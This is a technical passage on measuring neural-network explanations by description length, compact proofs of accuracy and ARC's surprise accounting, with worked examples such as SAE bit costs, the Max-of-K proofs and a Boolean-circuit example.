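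K(x) still depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Putting an interpreter in front of a program in one language turns it into a program in another, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. An interpreter of 10,000 bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can be hundreds of times longer than an explanation short enough to read, so this bound gives no useful guarantee for such explanations.

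The parity network from the discussion of vocabulary shows how large the constant can be. Written as 512 rules of ten tests each, the network's description takes at least 5,120 bits, even at 1 bit per test. A language that can define new words might define "parity" in about a hundred bits, and description length counts that definition only once, however often the word is used. Inventing a single word for the network's whole behaviour doesn't shorten the description, because the word's definition would be as long as a description of the network. This protection against invented words fails if the analyst chooses the language after seeing the network.

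No program can compute K(x) for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program would be perhaps a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that supposedly has no program shorter than a million bits. Trying all the short programs doesn't work either, since some never stop and there is no general way to tell which.

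Any program that prints the string gives an upper bound on its complexity, so every description length that researchers report is an upper bound. Lower bounds are much harder to get. Chaitin proved that each formal system of mathematics has a limit, and that the system can't prove any particular string's complexity is above it. Finzi and colleagues put this limit at no more than a few thousand bits for typical languages. An analyst can therefore show that a network has a short description by producing one, but can't prove that a network with millions of weights has no description shorter than, say, 100,000 bits.

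### The cost of an SAE in bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the version with an error limit to SAEs. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend in two parts. One part is the SAE's decoder, which the sender transmits only once. The other is a list, for each token, of the active latents and their values, from which the friend rebuilds an approximation of the activations. Naming one of D latents takes log₂ D bits, and its value takes B bits, so, leaving the decoder aside,

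bits per token ≈ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

One public SAE for GPT-2 Small has an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents. With 7 bits for each active latent's value and 14.6 bits to identify the latent, a description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the model's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. The formula slightly overstates the SAE's description length because it includes about 300 bits for the order of the 65 latents, which the receiver doesn't need. It also uses as many bits to identify common latents as rare ones, when common latents could have shorter codes.

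The comparison favours the SAE because it allows the SAE more error. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the raw activations are exact. If the missing 7% is spread evenly over the 768 numbers, each remaining error is about a quarter of the size of the original number, so it takes about 1.9 fewer bits to send at the same precision. Using the SAE and then correcting its errors would save 768 × 1.9, or about 1,470 bits, but require 1,405 bits for the SAE. This rough estimate suggests that the SAE's advantage over raw activations comes almost entirely from the tolerance for error.

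The formula also makes it possible to compare SAEs of different widths, which L0 alone does not. In the GPT-4 results, a dictionary of 16.8 million latents with 32 active gave a lower error than one of 131,072 latents with 128 active. At 7 bits per value, the larger dictionary needs 32 × 31 = 992 bits per token and the smaller one 128 × 24 = 3,072. Identifying each active latent takes more bits in the larger dictionary, but its total is still lower because fewer latents are active.

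### One-hot codes and the cost of the dictionary

At the sparse extreme, a "one-hot" dictionary has a separate latent for every possible text, so exactly one latent is active at a time. For texts of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, Ayonrinde and colleagues give a description length of 13,993 bits per token. Their own formula gives about 2,006, because naming one of the 50,257¹²⁸ texts takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, and the latent's value takes another 7. The published figure equals 1,999 × 7, so they seem to have multiplied where the formula adds.

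Their main conclusion still holds, because the SAE uses the fewest bits of the three, at 1,405. But the order of the other two reverses, and one-hot coding now uses fewer bits than raw activations.

Even 2,006 bits is too high if the dictionary needs entries only for the activations that are sent. For a billion tokens, 30 bits are enough to identify an entry, for a total of 37 bits per token, a small fraction of the SAE's description length. By this formula, the one-hot dictionary would be by far the best explanation, although it only stores a copy of the data.

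The formula understates the description length because it leaves out the dictionary. Each entry of the one-hot dictionary is a list of 768 numbers, which takes 5,376 bits to send, and the friend uses it for only one token. The total is therefore about 5,413 bits per token, slightly more than sending the activations directly.

Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length but leave it out of the per-token figures, because its size is fixed and its share becomes negligible with enough data. The GPT-2 SAE's decoder has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers, which takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number.

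| Tokens sent | Decoder bits per token | Total bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13,440 | 14,845 |
| 1 million | 134 | 1,539 |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 1,405 |

The SAE gives a shorter description than raw activations after about 34,000 tokens, or 264 texts of 128 tokens. For someone who wants to understand a single conversation, the top row of the table applies, and their situation is worse if they have to learn the whole dictionary first. But they could look up only the latents that occur in that conversation.

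### Handwritten digits

To choose an SAE by description length, Ayonrinde and colleagues first set the largest error they will accept. They train SAEs with different widths and values of L0 that stay within this limit. They then round each SAE's latent activations as coarsely as the limit allows, calculate how many bits the rounded values take, and pick the SAE that needs the fewest.

They tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. All the SAEs had about the same squared error on test images (0.015), and rounding the activations to about 5 bits changed it by only 0.0001. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width:

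- Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had latents for small spots and fragments of digits. Their descriptions were long because so many values had to be sent.
- Very wide SAEs with a low L0 had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. Their descriptions were long because naming a latent took more bits.
- The SAE with the shortest description had latents for longer strokes that several digits could share.

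Comparing the SAEs by error and L0 would favour the one that memorised digits, since all of them had the same error and it had the lowest L0. The method's choice of strokes is encouraging, but the judgment that strokes are the more meaningful parts came from looking at a sample of latents, and images of digits are much simpler than a language model's activations. The method can also only choose among trained SAEs, so it requires training many of them.

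Short descriptions aren't necessarily readable. Nobody can read a compressed computer file, for example. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, meaning that an explanation of several latents together is approximately the sum of the explanations of each one. Without it, a reader would have to study combinations of latents, and 25,000 latents form more than 300 million pairs. Ordinary SAEs meet the requirement because the decoder adds up directions. A decoder that combines latents nonlinearly might give shorter descriptions but would fail the requirement.

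### When splitting a latent saves bits

Trained SAEs often split one concept over several latents, and optimizing for low L0 encourages this. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small example to show when such splitting also reduces description length. Suppose A and B are binary features, each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each feature, or three latents that are never active together, one for "A only", one for "B only" and one for "both".

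Sending whether a latent with probability p is active takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Two latents cost 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per token. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens, so the three latents have probabilities of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 and cost 0.436 + 0.436 + 0.081, or about 0.954 bits. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08.

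| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 is lower with three latents, whether the features are independent or usually occur together. Description length is lower with two latents when the features are independent and with three when they usually occur together. The switch happens when they occur together on about 2.5% of tokens.

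Three latents are preferred only when each latent is sent separately. If the sender and the receiver both know that B usually comes with A, the sender can transmit A first and then B with a code that depends on A. In the second case this takes 0.680 bits, slightly less than the split dictionary, and needs only two latents, so splitting isn't the only way to exploit the correlation.

The same applies to absorption, where a general latent stays off whenever a more specific one is active. Take the earlier toy model, in which a general feature is present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. Three ways of sending them give different results:

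| Dictionary and code | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct latents, sent separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| General latent off when the specific one is on, sent separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Correct latents, specific one sent only if the general one is on | 0.30 | 0.992 |

With the usual code, absorption lowers description length just as it lowers L0. The third row is an example of the tree-shaped dictionaries that Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend, in which a latent for "bird" can be active only if the one for "animal" is. They show that such a tree always beats the dictionary in the second row, though only by 0.016 bits here. Someone who measured description length with the usual code would still pick the wrong dictionary.

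### Decomposing the weights

SAEs describe activations, but one can also try to describe a network's weights in few bits. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split all of a network's weights into components, each as large as the network itself but mostly simple or zero. The components should add up to the original weights, and only a few of them should be needed for any one input. The length of the explanation for an input x is

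L(x) = sum over active components c of [ log₂ C + α × rank(c) ]

C is the number of components, so identifying one takes log₂ C bits. A component's rank is the number of independent directions its weight matrices use, summed over all layers, and α is the number of bits per direction.

Suppose there are 1,024 components, so a name takes 10 bits, and α is 8. Describing two active rank-1 components takes 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits. Merging them into one rank-2 component reduces this to 10 + 16 = 26 bits, but all 26 are needed even when only half of the component is useful. If each rank-1 component is active on 10% of inputs and both are active on 8%, the merged component is active on 12%. The separate components then take 3.6 bits per input on average and the merged one 3.12, so merging is better. With α at 32, the averages are 8.4 bits for the separate components and 8.88 for the merged one, so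 it is better to keep them separate.

Braun and colleagues describe α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0, all components merge back into the original network, and with a very large α every component has rank 1. So although the formula is in bits, the analyst still has to choose α, much like λ in a weighted sum.

A short description can also be false. For example, a network could be split into small expert networks, each good at one task but unrelated to how the original network works. One extra component, equal to the original weights minus all the experts, makes the parts sum to the original weights. Each input needs only one expert, so the description is very short, but it contains nothing true about how the network works. Braun and colleagues exclude this case with the stricter requirement that the output stay the same when inactive components are removed partly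 or in any combination. Removing some of the experts but not the extra component would change the output.

The training method only approximates these goals. It replaces rank with a smoother quantity and uses gradients to estimate which components matter. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, but it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. Its method breaks each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces and trains small networks to predict how much each piece matters for a given input. To test the predictions, it shrinks the pieces predicted to be unimportant by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. It worked on all the earlier toy models and on two harder ones. It drops the rank term from the training objective, since every piece has rank 1, and leaves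 the merging of pieces into larger components as a separate step.

Nobody knows the true mechanisms in language models, so it is hard to check whether a decomposition is right. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports that removing one or two rank-1 pieces from GPT-2 Small made the model less likely to produce "golf" for Tiger Woods without affecting most unrelated examples. However, the evidence that the decompositions are faithful comes largely from such removals. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends parameter decomposition to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small, using 442,368 components, and notes that some mechanisms may need a finer decomposition.

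In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, except the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Their new method, VPD, still shrinks the unimportant pieces at random, but also searches for the most damaging way to shrink them. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, with an average of 205 active per token. Naming 205 pieces out of 10,000 takes about 2,700 bits, not counting the bits needed to describe what each piece does.

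Keeping only the pieces predicted to matter raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces were fairly robust to a 20-step search for damaging combinations, but after a 160-step search the output was nothing like the original's.

The researchers compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder by replacing all four MLP blocks and plotting the rise in loss against size. They measured size with three counts rather than in bits: active parts per module, active parts per MLP output, and total active parameters. VPD dominated the transcoders on all three. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train on the output of each layer. When the researchers trained all the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer dominated, although its results depended less on the choice of objective than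 the transcoders' did.

### The cost of understanding the parts

A decomposition can be short and still have parts that nobody understands. Gauderis and colleagues therefore divide the length of an explanation into two costs:

- The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect.
- The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to connect the parts to concepts that a person already has.

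They prove that the sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation. They also require each part's description to be detailed enough to reconstruct, within a tolerance, what that part does. For example, "a mathematical function" would be a true description of a part but not a detailed enough one.

Their worked example of representation cost is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and outputs scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in a diagram of the classifier.

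| Version of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts that share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, but the colour part reads only its own inputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

They write that the exact number of bits assigned to each box or wire matters less than the direction of the change. The last step saves bits whatever that number is, because it removes both a wire and some weights. But if each box or wire took more than about 75 bits, the single matrix would be the shortest description of the three. Whether 75 bits is too much depends on how hard people find it to follow a wire, which is the kind of difficulty the interpretation cost is supposed to measure.

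The "parsimony criterion" of Gauderis and colleagues combines the two costs. Rewriting a model in simpler parts improves the explanation if and only if the representation cost falls by at least as much as the interpretation cost rises. The last step in the table saves 80 bits, so it improves the explanation unless the new parts take more than 80 extra bits to interpret. That step cuts a wire between two unrelated tasks, which probably makes the parts easier to interpret. In general, though, nobody knows how to measure interpretation cost in bits.

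Gauderis and colleagues propose avoiding this problem with a "comonotonic" code, which assigns shorter lengths only to models that are at least as easy to interpret. With such a code, every rewriting that shortens the representation satisfies the criterion. The guarantee is correct, but it assumes a code that already ranks models by ease of interpretation, and finding one is the hard part. They say that the code in the worked example is naive and doesn't have this property.

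A code could give shorter descriptions to sparse or hierarchical models because people are likely to find them easier, but this is a guess that needs testing. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, new concepts slowed readers far more than extra lines did, so a code that tracked human effort would have to add far more bits for a new term than for an extra line. The right code lengths for the parts of a neural network diagram may be quite different from those for a short rule set.

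### Observers with limited time

Gauderis and colleagues also note that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human reader. They suggest epiplexity as an alternative. Finzi and colleagues define it with a two-part code that has a time limit. Among all programs that run within time T, they take the program P* that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1 ÷ P(X))

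where P(X) is the probability the program gives to the data X. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and the remaining term is the "time-bounded entropy". Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that an observer with limited computing power can find, and time-bounded entropy what looks random to that observer.

Pseudorandom numbers show how time-bounded entropy and epiplexity differ from Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity because the program and key together are short. An observer who doesn't have the key and can't try every possible key does little better than guessing, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero.

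Finzi and colleagues also measured epiplexity on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and its two neighbours, so 8 bits can specify a rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given its starting state. Rule 15 was easy to learn and had low entropy and low epiplexity. The models made no progress on rule 30, which had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 had high epiplexity, because the models kept improving as they got more computation. The three rules are equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity would barely differ between them.

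Rule 30 also shows a gap between the definition and the measurement. Applying the rule directly takes 64 × 48, or about 3,000, table look-ups, far less computation than one run of a language model. A short, fast program can therefore predict every row exactly, so under the definition the entropy of the result given the starting row should be close to zero. The high measured value reflects only what a language model learned in training, whereas the definition allows any program that runs within time T.

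The simpler method's estimate is the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. Finzi and colleagues explain that this is a difference between two upper bounds, so it isn't an upper bound itself. A second method gives a proper code for the trained model but typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The first method's estimates are usually several times higher, although the two methods rank similar datasets in similar ways.

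Finzi and colleagues want to use epiplexity to choose training data, where a high value is good because the model has more to learn. For explanations, one would treat the network's answers as the data and a person as the observer, and a low value would be good. Because epiplexity comes from minimising a sum, it would then have the drawback of depending on the amount of data as well as on the network. In the bank example, the best list grows from 25 bits to 85 when the number of applications passes about 330, although the network stays the same.

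The bank could instead combine a time limit with an error limit by looking for the shortest list that matches the network on 95% of applications and that an officer can apply in under a minute. It could check the first condition by running the network and the second by timing officers. A one-line description of rule 30 would fail the second condition, since nobody can do 3,000 look-ups by hand in a minute.

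## Proof length against tightness of the guarantee

Understanding a network should reduce the work of checking it. Suppose the bank's network took forty yes-or-no facts as input. Checking a claim about every possible applicant by running the network would take 2⁴⁰ runs, or about a trillion. If we could prove from the weights that only ten of the facts ever affect the answer, 1,024 runs would be enough.

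*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a small model to construct a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some value b. It measures the explanation's complexity by the amount of computation needed to check the proof, and its fidelity by how close b comes to the true accuracy.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

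The proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this design, never returns a number higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that program running on one particular model and returning b. Gross and colleagues count only the second part as the proof's length, because the first is much shorter than even the list of weights.

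A wrong explanation can't lead to a false guarantee. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) require the program to return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it is given. If the explanation is wrong, the program has to allow for a large gap between the real model and the one described, so it returns a low bound b.

At one end of the scale, a trivial program returns 0 for every model without using the weights. Accuracy is never below 0, so this bound is valid but useless. At the other end, a brute-force program runs the model on every input and returns the exact accuracy. No proof needs to be longer than this one. It requires no understanding of the model, much like an explanation that just copies the network.

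### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a task called Max-of-K, in which a model reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough for a brute-force proof. The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP block. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

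The models solve the task by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 50 gets about 41 times as much as a 47. The copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters only in the rare inputs where all four numbers are that small. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

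One can write such a model as a few tables. An attention table gives the final number's attention score for each number in the input. A copying table gives the effect of each attended number on the score of each possible answer, and a direct table gives the final number's effect on the answer. Two small tables give the effects of position.

### A proof that checks fewer cases

The "cubic" proof uses these tables to avoid running the model on every input. In the input 10, 20, 50, 30, for example, the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. Gross and colleagues prove that the model must get this input right if it is right on every input ending in 30 that contains only 10, 30 and 50 or only 20, 30 and 50. Roughly speaking, the attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of 10 and 20 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone.

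The program therefore needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the final number and one other. There are fewer than 90,000 of these, each with a few cases for how often the third number appears. The program assumes the least favourable order instead of trying every one, which loses little accuracy because position hardly matters. The work grows with the cube of the size of the number range, hence the name.

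The "sub-cubic" proofs do not check every triple. If the largest number is 50, for example, the program might group all numbers up to 45 together and assume that the most harmful of them is present. If the model might fail in that case, the program counts the whole group as wrong.

Assuming the worst for each table separately can make the bound much looser. Suppose one table adds 10 to a score when the largest number is odd, another subtracts 10 then, and both add 0 when it is even. The true total is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of one table into the other before taking minimums, which gives the correct 0 here. Without this step, the main sub-cubic proof's bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

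### The measured frontier

They wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. The table gives results for a selection of these, averaged over the 151 models, with the number of arithmetic operations rounded to a power of 2.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
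| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct tables | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |
| The same, with cheaper error checks | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

By these figures, the cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than 5 percentage points. The brute-force figure may be too high, because a direct count gives roughly 2¹⁶ operations for one run of a model this small, or 2⁴⁰ for all the inputs. On that count, the cubic proof would still take about 30,000 times fewer operations.

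As far as the rounded figures show, the plain sub-cubic proof takes no more computation than the three variants below it and gives at least as tight a bound. The simplifications were meant to save work, but every variant still multiplies out the copying table, a step Gross and colleagues could not shorten, so savings on the attention and direct tables hardly affect the total.

The cubic proof's advantage over brute force increases with K. On models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take far too much computation, while the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes. For 5 and 10 numbers, it guarantees at least 94.1% and 91.4%.

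### What shorter proofs have to do with understanding

Gross and colleagues find that shorter proofs seem to require and provide more understanding of the model. They measure understanding by counting "unexplained dimensions", the numbers that a proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them. The brute-force proof has 2³⁰ of these, 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ inputs. The cubic proof has 12,800, or about 2¹⁴, which are the entries of three 64-by-64 tables and two 64-by-4 tables.

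Across all the proofs, fewer unexplained dimensions went with fewer operations. Part of this correlation is built in, since a program that looks up more numbers also does more arithmetic. Most of it comes from the large gaps between brute force, the cubic proof and the rest. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, the one with the fewest unexplained dimensions takes the most operations.

The evidence that short proofs provide understanding is more limited. In one example, replacing each row of the direct table with the average row barely changed the bound, so the direct effect hardly depends on the final number. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

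More faithful explanations also give tighter bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs treat the attention table as a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. How well this fits varies between the 151 models, and can be measured by the ratio of the main pattern's strength to that of the next strongest. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the fitted bound rises from 54% of the true accuracy at a ratio of 500 to 59% at a ratio of 750. The ratio accounts for about 40% of the variation in the bound (R² = 0.41).

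When Gross and colleagues pooled all the strategies, those that used more understanding tended to give looser bounds. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding are also shorter, and shorter proofs leave out more detail. A fair comparison of two explanations therefore has to hold proof length fixed.

### Why small errors ruin short proofs

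An explanation of a neural network leaves out small leftover effects that look like noise. In practice, these effects mostly cancel, but a proof has to assume the worst unless it can rule it out. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a 2026 paper discussed below, gives a simple recursion for how the worst case grows across layers:

error after this layer ≤ s × error after the previous layer + new error in this layer

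Here s is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Suppose the explanation of each layer is off by 0.01. The last column of the table shows the typical size of the total error if the errors are independent and no layer stretches them.

| Layers | Worst case, s = 2 | Worst case, s = 1 | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
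| 10 | 10.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 10,486 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If the model answers correctly whenever the error is below 0.5, a proof with s = 2 guarantees the correct answer for five layers but not for six, where the bound is 0.63 even though the actual error might be tiny.

The same thing happens inside the one-layer Max-of-K model, because its attention table is the product of four matrices. In the finished table, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so simplifying the table to that pattern loses very little. But computing the finished table is one of the computation-heavy steps that a short proof has to avoid. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each of the four matrices and assumed the worst case for how the parts left out combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

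The loss depends heavily on the method used to bound the errors. With the direct table simplified, one method proved an accuracy of 0.633. Another, which used only the strengths of the leftover patterns, took about the same number of operations but proved an accuracy of 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

Gross and colleagues call these leftovers "structureless" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't accumulate. If so, better interpretability research would not remove the problem.

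### Other tasks and other kinds of guarantee

Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two permutations of five objects, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Their program builds an idealised model that follows the explanation exactly and finds the margin by which it scores the right answer above the others. This margin is the same on every input because the idealised model is symmetric, so a single run is enough to find it. The program then bounds how much smaller the margin can be in the real model. If the idealised margin is 5 and the real model can reduce it by at most 3, the real model must be right on that input.

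They trained 100 such networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for brute force, and its bound was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Many of the networks with poor bounds differed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. Excluding the networks that differed raised the average bound from 50.4% to 91.7%. The higher figure may make the explanation look better than it is, because the researchers looked for such differences after seeing the poor bounds.

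An earlier explanation of the same networks gave a bound of 0% every time. Wu and colleagues don't take this as a refutation, because the explanation describes real properties of the neurons and their own assumptions in turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound is only weak evidence against it. They consider success in experiments that disable or alter parts of a network to be only weak evidence for an explanation. Such experiments had given results in the direction the earlier explanation predicted, even on a network for which it could not be true.

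Proofs about MLP blocks are harder to shorten than proofs about attention because MLP neurons respond nonlinearly. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the MLP in a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. The MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle under a curve. Since the curve's slope is never more than 2, Yip and colleagues could bound the error of every rectangle from its width and position, without running the model on any input. The bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70 for the model's four main frequencies, while the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. The bounds are informative because they are below 1, but they are 11 to 16 times too large. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that partly cancel in ways they can't compute efficiently.

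Writing a new proof by hand for each model and task takes a lot of work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The recipe gives a useful bound for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model, because the errors are too large. Some of the error arises because several latents influence the same neuron. On a language model with 33 million parameters, training the crosscoder with a penalty on this overlap raised the strongest latent's average share of the influence on a neuron from 30% to 60%, and reconstruction hardly worsened. Raising the share to 80% increased the reconstruction loss by 20%.

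*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. It does this with neural-network verifiers, programs that bound a network's outputs over such a region. These guarantees hold near particular inputs, whereas Gross and colleagues' bounds cover the whole input distribution.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to SAEs and transcoders for language models. For a given sentence, it builds a region that contains the versions with words replaced by synonyms, and bounds the largest difference between the original activations and the SAE's reconstruction anywhere in that region. On GPT-2, this bound grew in later layers. Searches for bad inputs also found larger differences there, so the loss of fidelity was real. Training an SAE to be easier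 to verify cut the bound by about 90% and left the SAE with 81% fewer active latents. This improved both fidelity and simplicity, which suggests that standard training had stopped well short of the frontier for this kind of guarantee. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active latents provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed. The model itself may be partly responsible, since its predicted next word changed for 21% of single-word paraphrases.

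### Whether proofs can work for large models

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a model's mechanism on both accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues similarly argue for using them as a measuring tool. They think the difficulties in writing proofs are difficulties in understanding the networks, though they don't claim to have solved how to explain large models. Their success with 20 numbers shows that a proof can still take little compute when the number of possible inputs is astronomical. The results with penalties and verifiers also suggest that developers could train models or dictionaries to be easier to reason about.

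But the proofs require a lot of computation even before noise becomes a problem. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens form about 2.5 billion pairs and 127 trillion triples. For a one-layer model with this vocabulary, a cubic proof would have to consider a large share of the triples, and a sub-cubic proof would have to work through the pairs. Verifiers don't yet cover whole language models either. Ladner and Althoff check each layer separately, using a region built from the activations at that layer, so their bounds don't combine into a guarantee for the full model.

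A proof also needs an exact statement to prove. "The output is the largest number" is easy to state exactly, but nobody has a formal definition of a helpful or honest answer. A proof can instead bound a language model's prediction loss, and Gross and colleagues say that extending their method from accuracy to a loss of this kind takes little work. But a bound on average loss gives little information about rare and dangerous behaviour.

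Like description length, proof length doesn't measure how hard an explanation is for a person to follow. Two explanations could need equally long proofs even if one relied on a familiar idea and the other on a table of numbers.

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees to deal with the noise, and using heuristic explanations that assume leftover errors are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. Researchers have built an estimator of this kind for the same Max-of-K task.

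## Surprise accounting: charging for length and for what is left unexplained

A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate of how a network behaves, whereas a proof gives a guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical AI safety research, developed this approach. The main reason for it, which Jacob Hilton explains in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), is that it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Treating the digits as random gives a best guess of 1/10, which would have to be revised if someone found a pattern in them. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, without having to rule out every possible structure.

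Researchers who study circuits already reason like this. If an early neuron that detects curves feeds strongly into a later one, they conclude that the first helps activate the second. A proof would have to show that no other neuron cancels the effect, but researchers assume that none does until somebody finds one that does.

ARC has also produced a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K model, by Gabriel Wu, that roughly follows the cubic proof. Wu approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and ARC reports that his estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are. But the estimates come with no guarantee, and they could be too high if the errors line up in a way that nobody has noticed.

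### A single total in bits

Surprise accounting is ARC's method for scoring a heuristic explanation. It asks how surprising a network's behaviour is to someone who has the explanation, and adds the surprise of the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term is the surprise of the facts that had to hold for the explanation to fit. If an explanation relies on ten facts, each with probability one half, this term is 10 bits. The second term is the surprise of the behaviour under the probabilities that the explanation gives. ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Unlike proof length and tightness, the two terms have the same unit, so they can be added.

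### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top half is a tree of seven gates, in which four combine the inputs in pairs, two combine those results, and one produces a single output. The bottom half has the same shape and inputs, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Every gate is an AND or an OR, and any input to a gate may first pass through a NOT, which reverses it. The gates and NOTs look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

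| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Someone who knows nothing about the circuit would give each output an even chance of being TRUE, so 256 TRUEs have a surprise of 256 bits.

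An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Knowing that the final gate is an OR therefore reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could equally have been an AND.

The pattern of NOTs takes longer to describe. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs, counting the two inputs to the final gate as one pair. In the first layer, exactly one member of every pair has a NOT. In the later layers, either both members have one or neither does. Each of these 15 facts had a 50% chance of being true, so together they add 15 bits of surprise.

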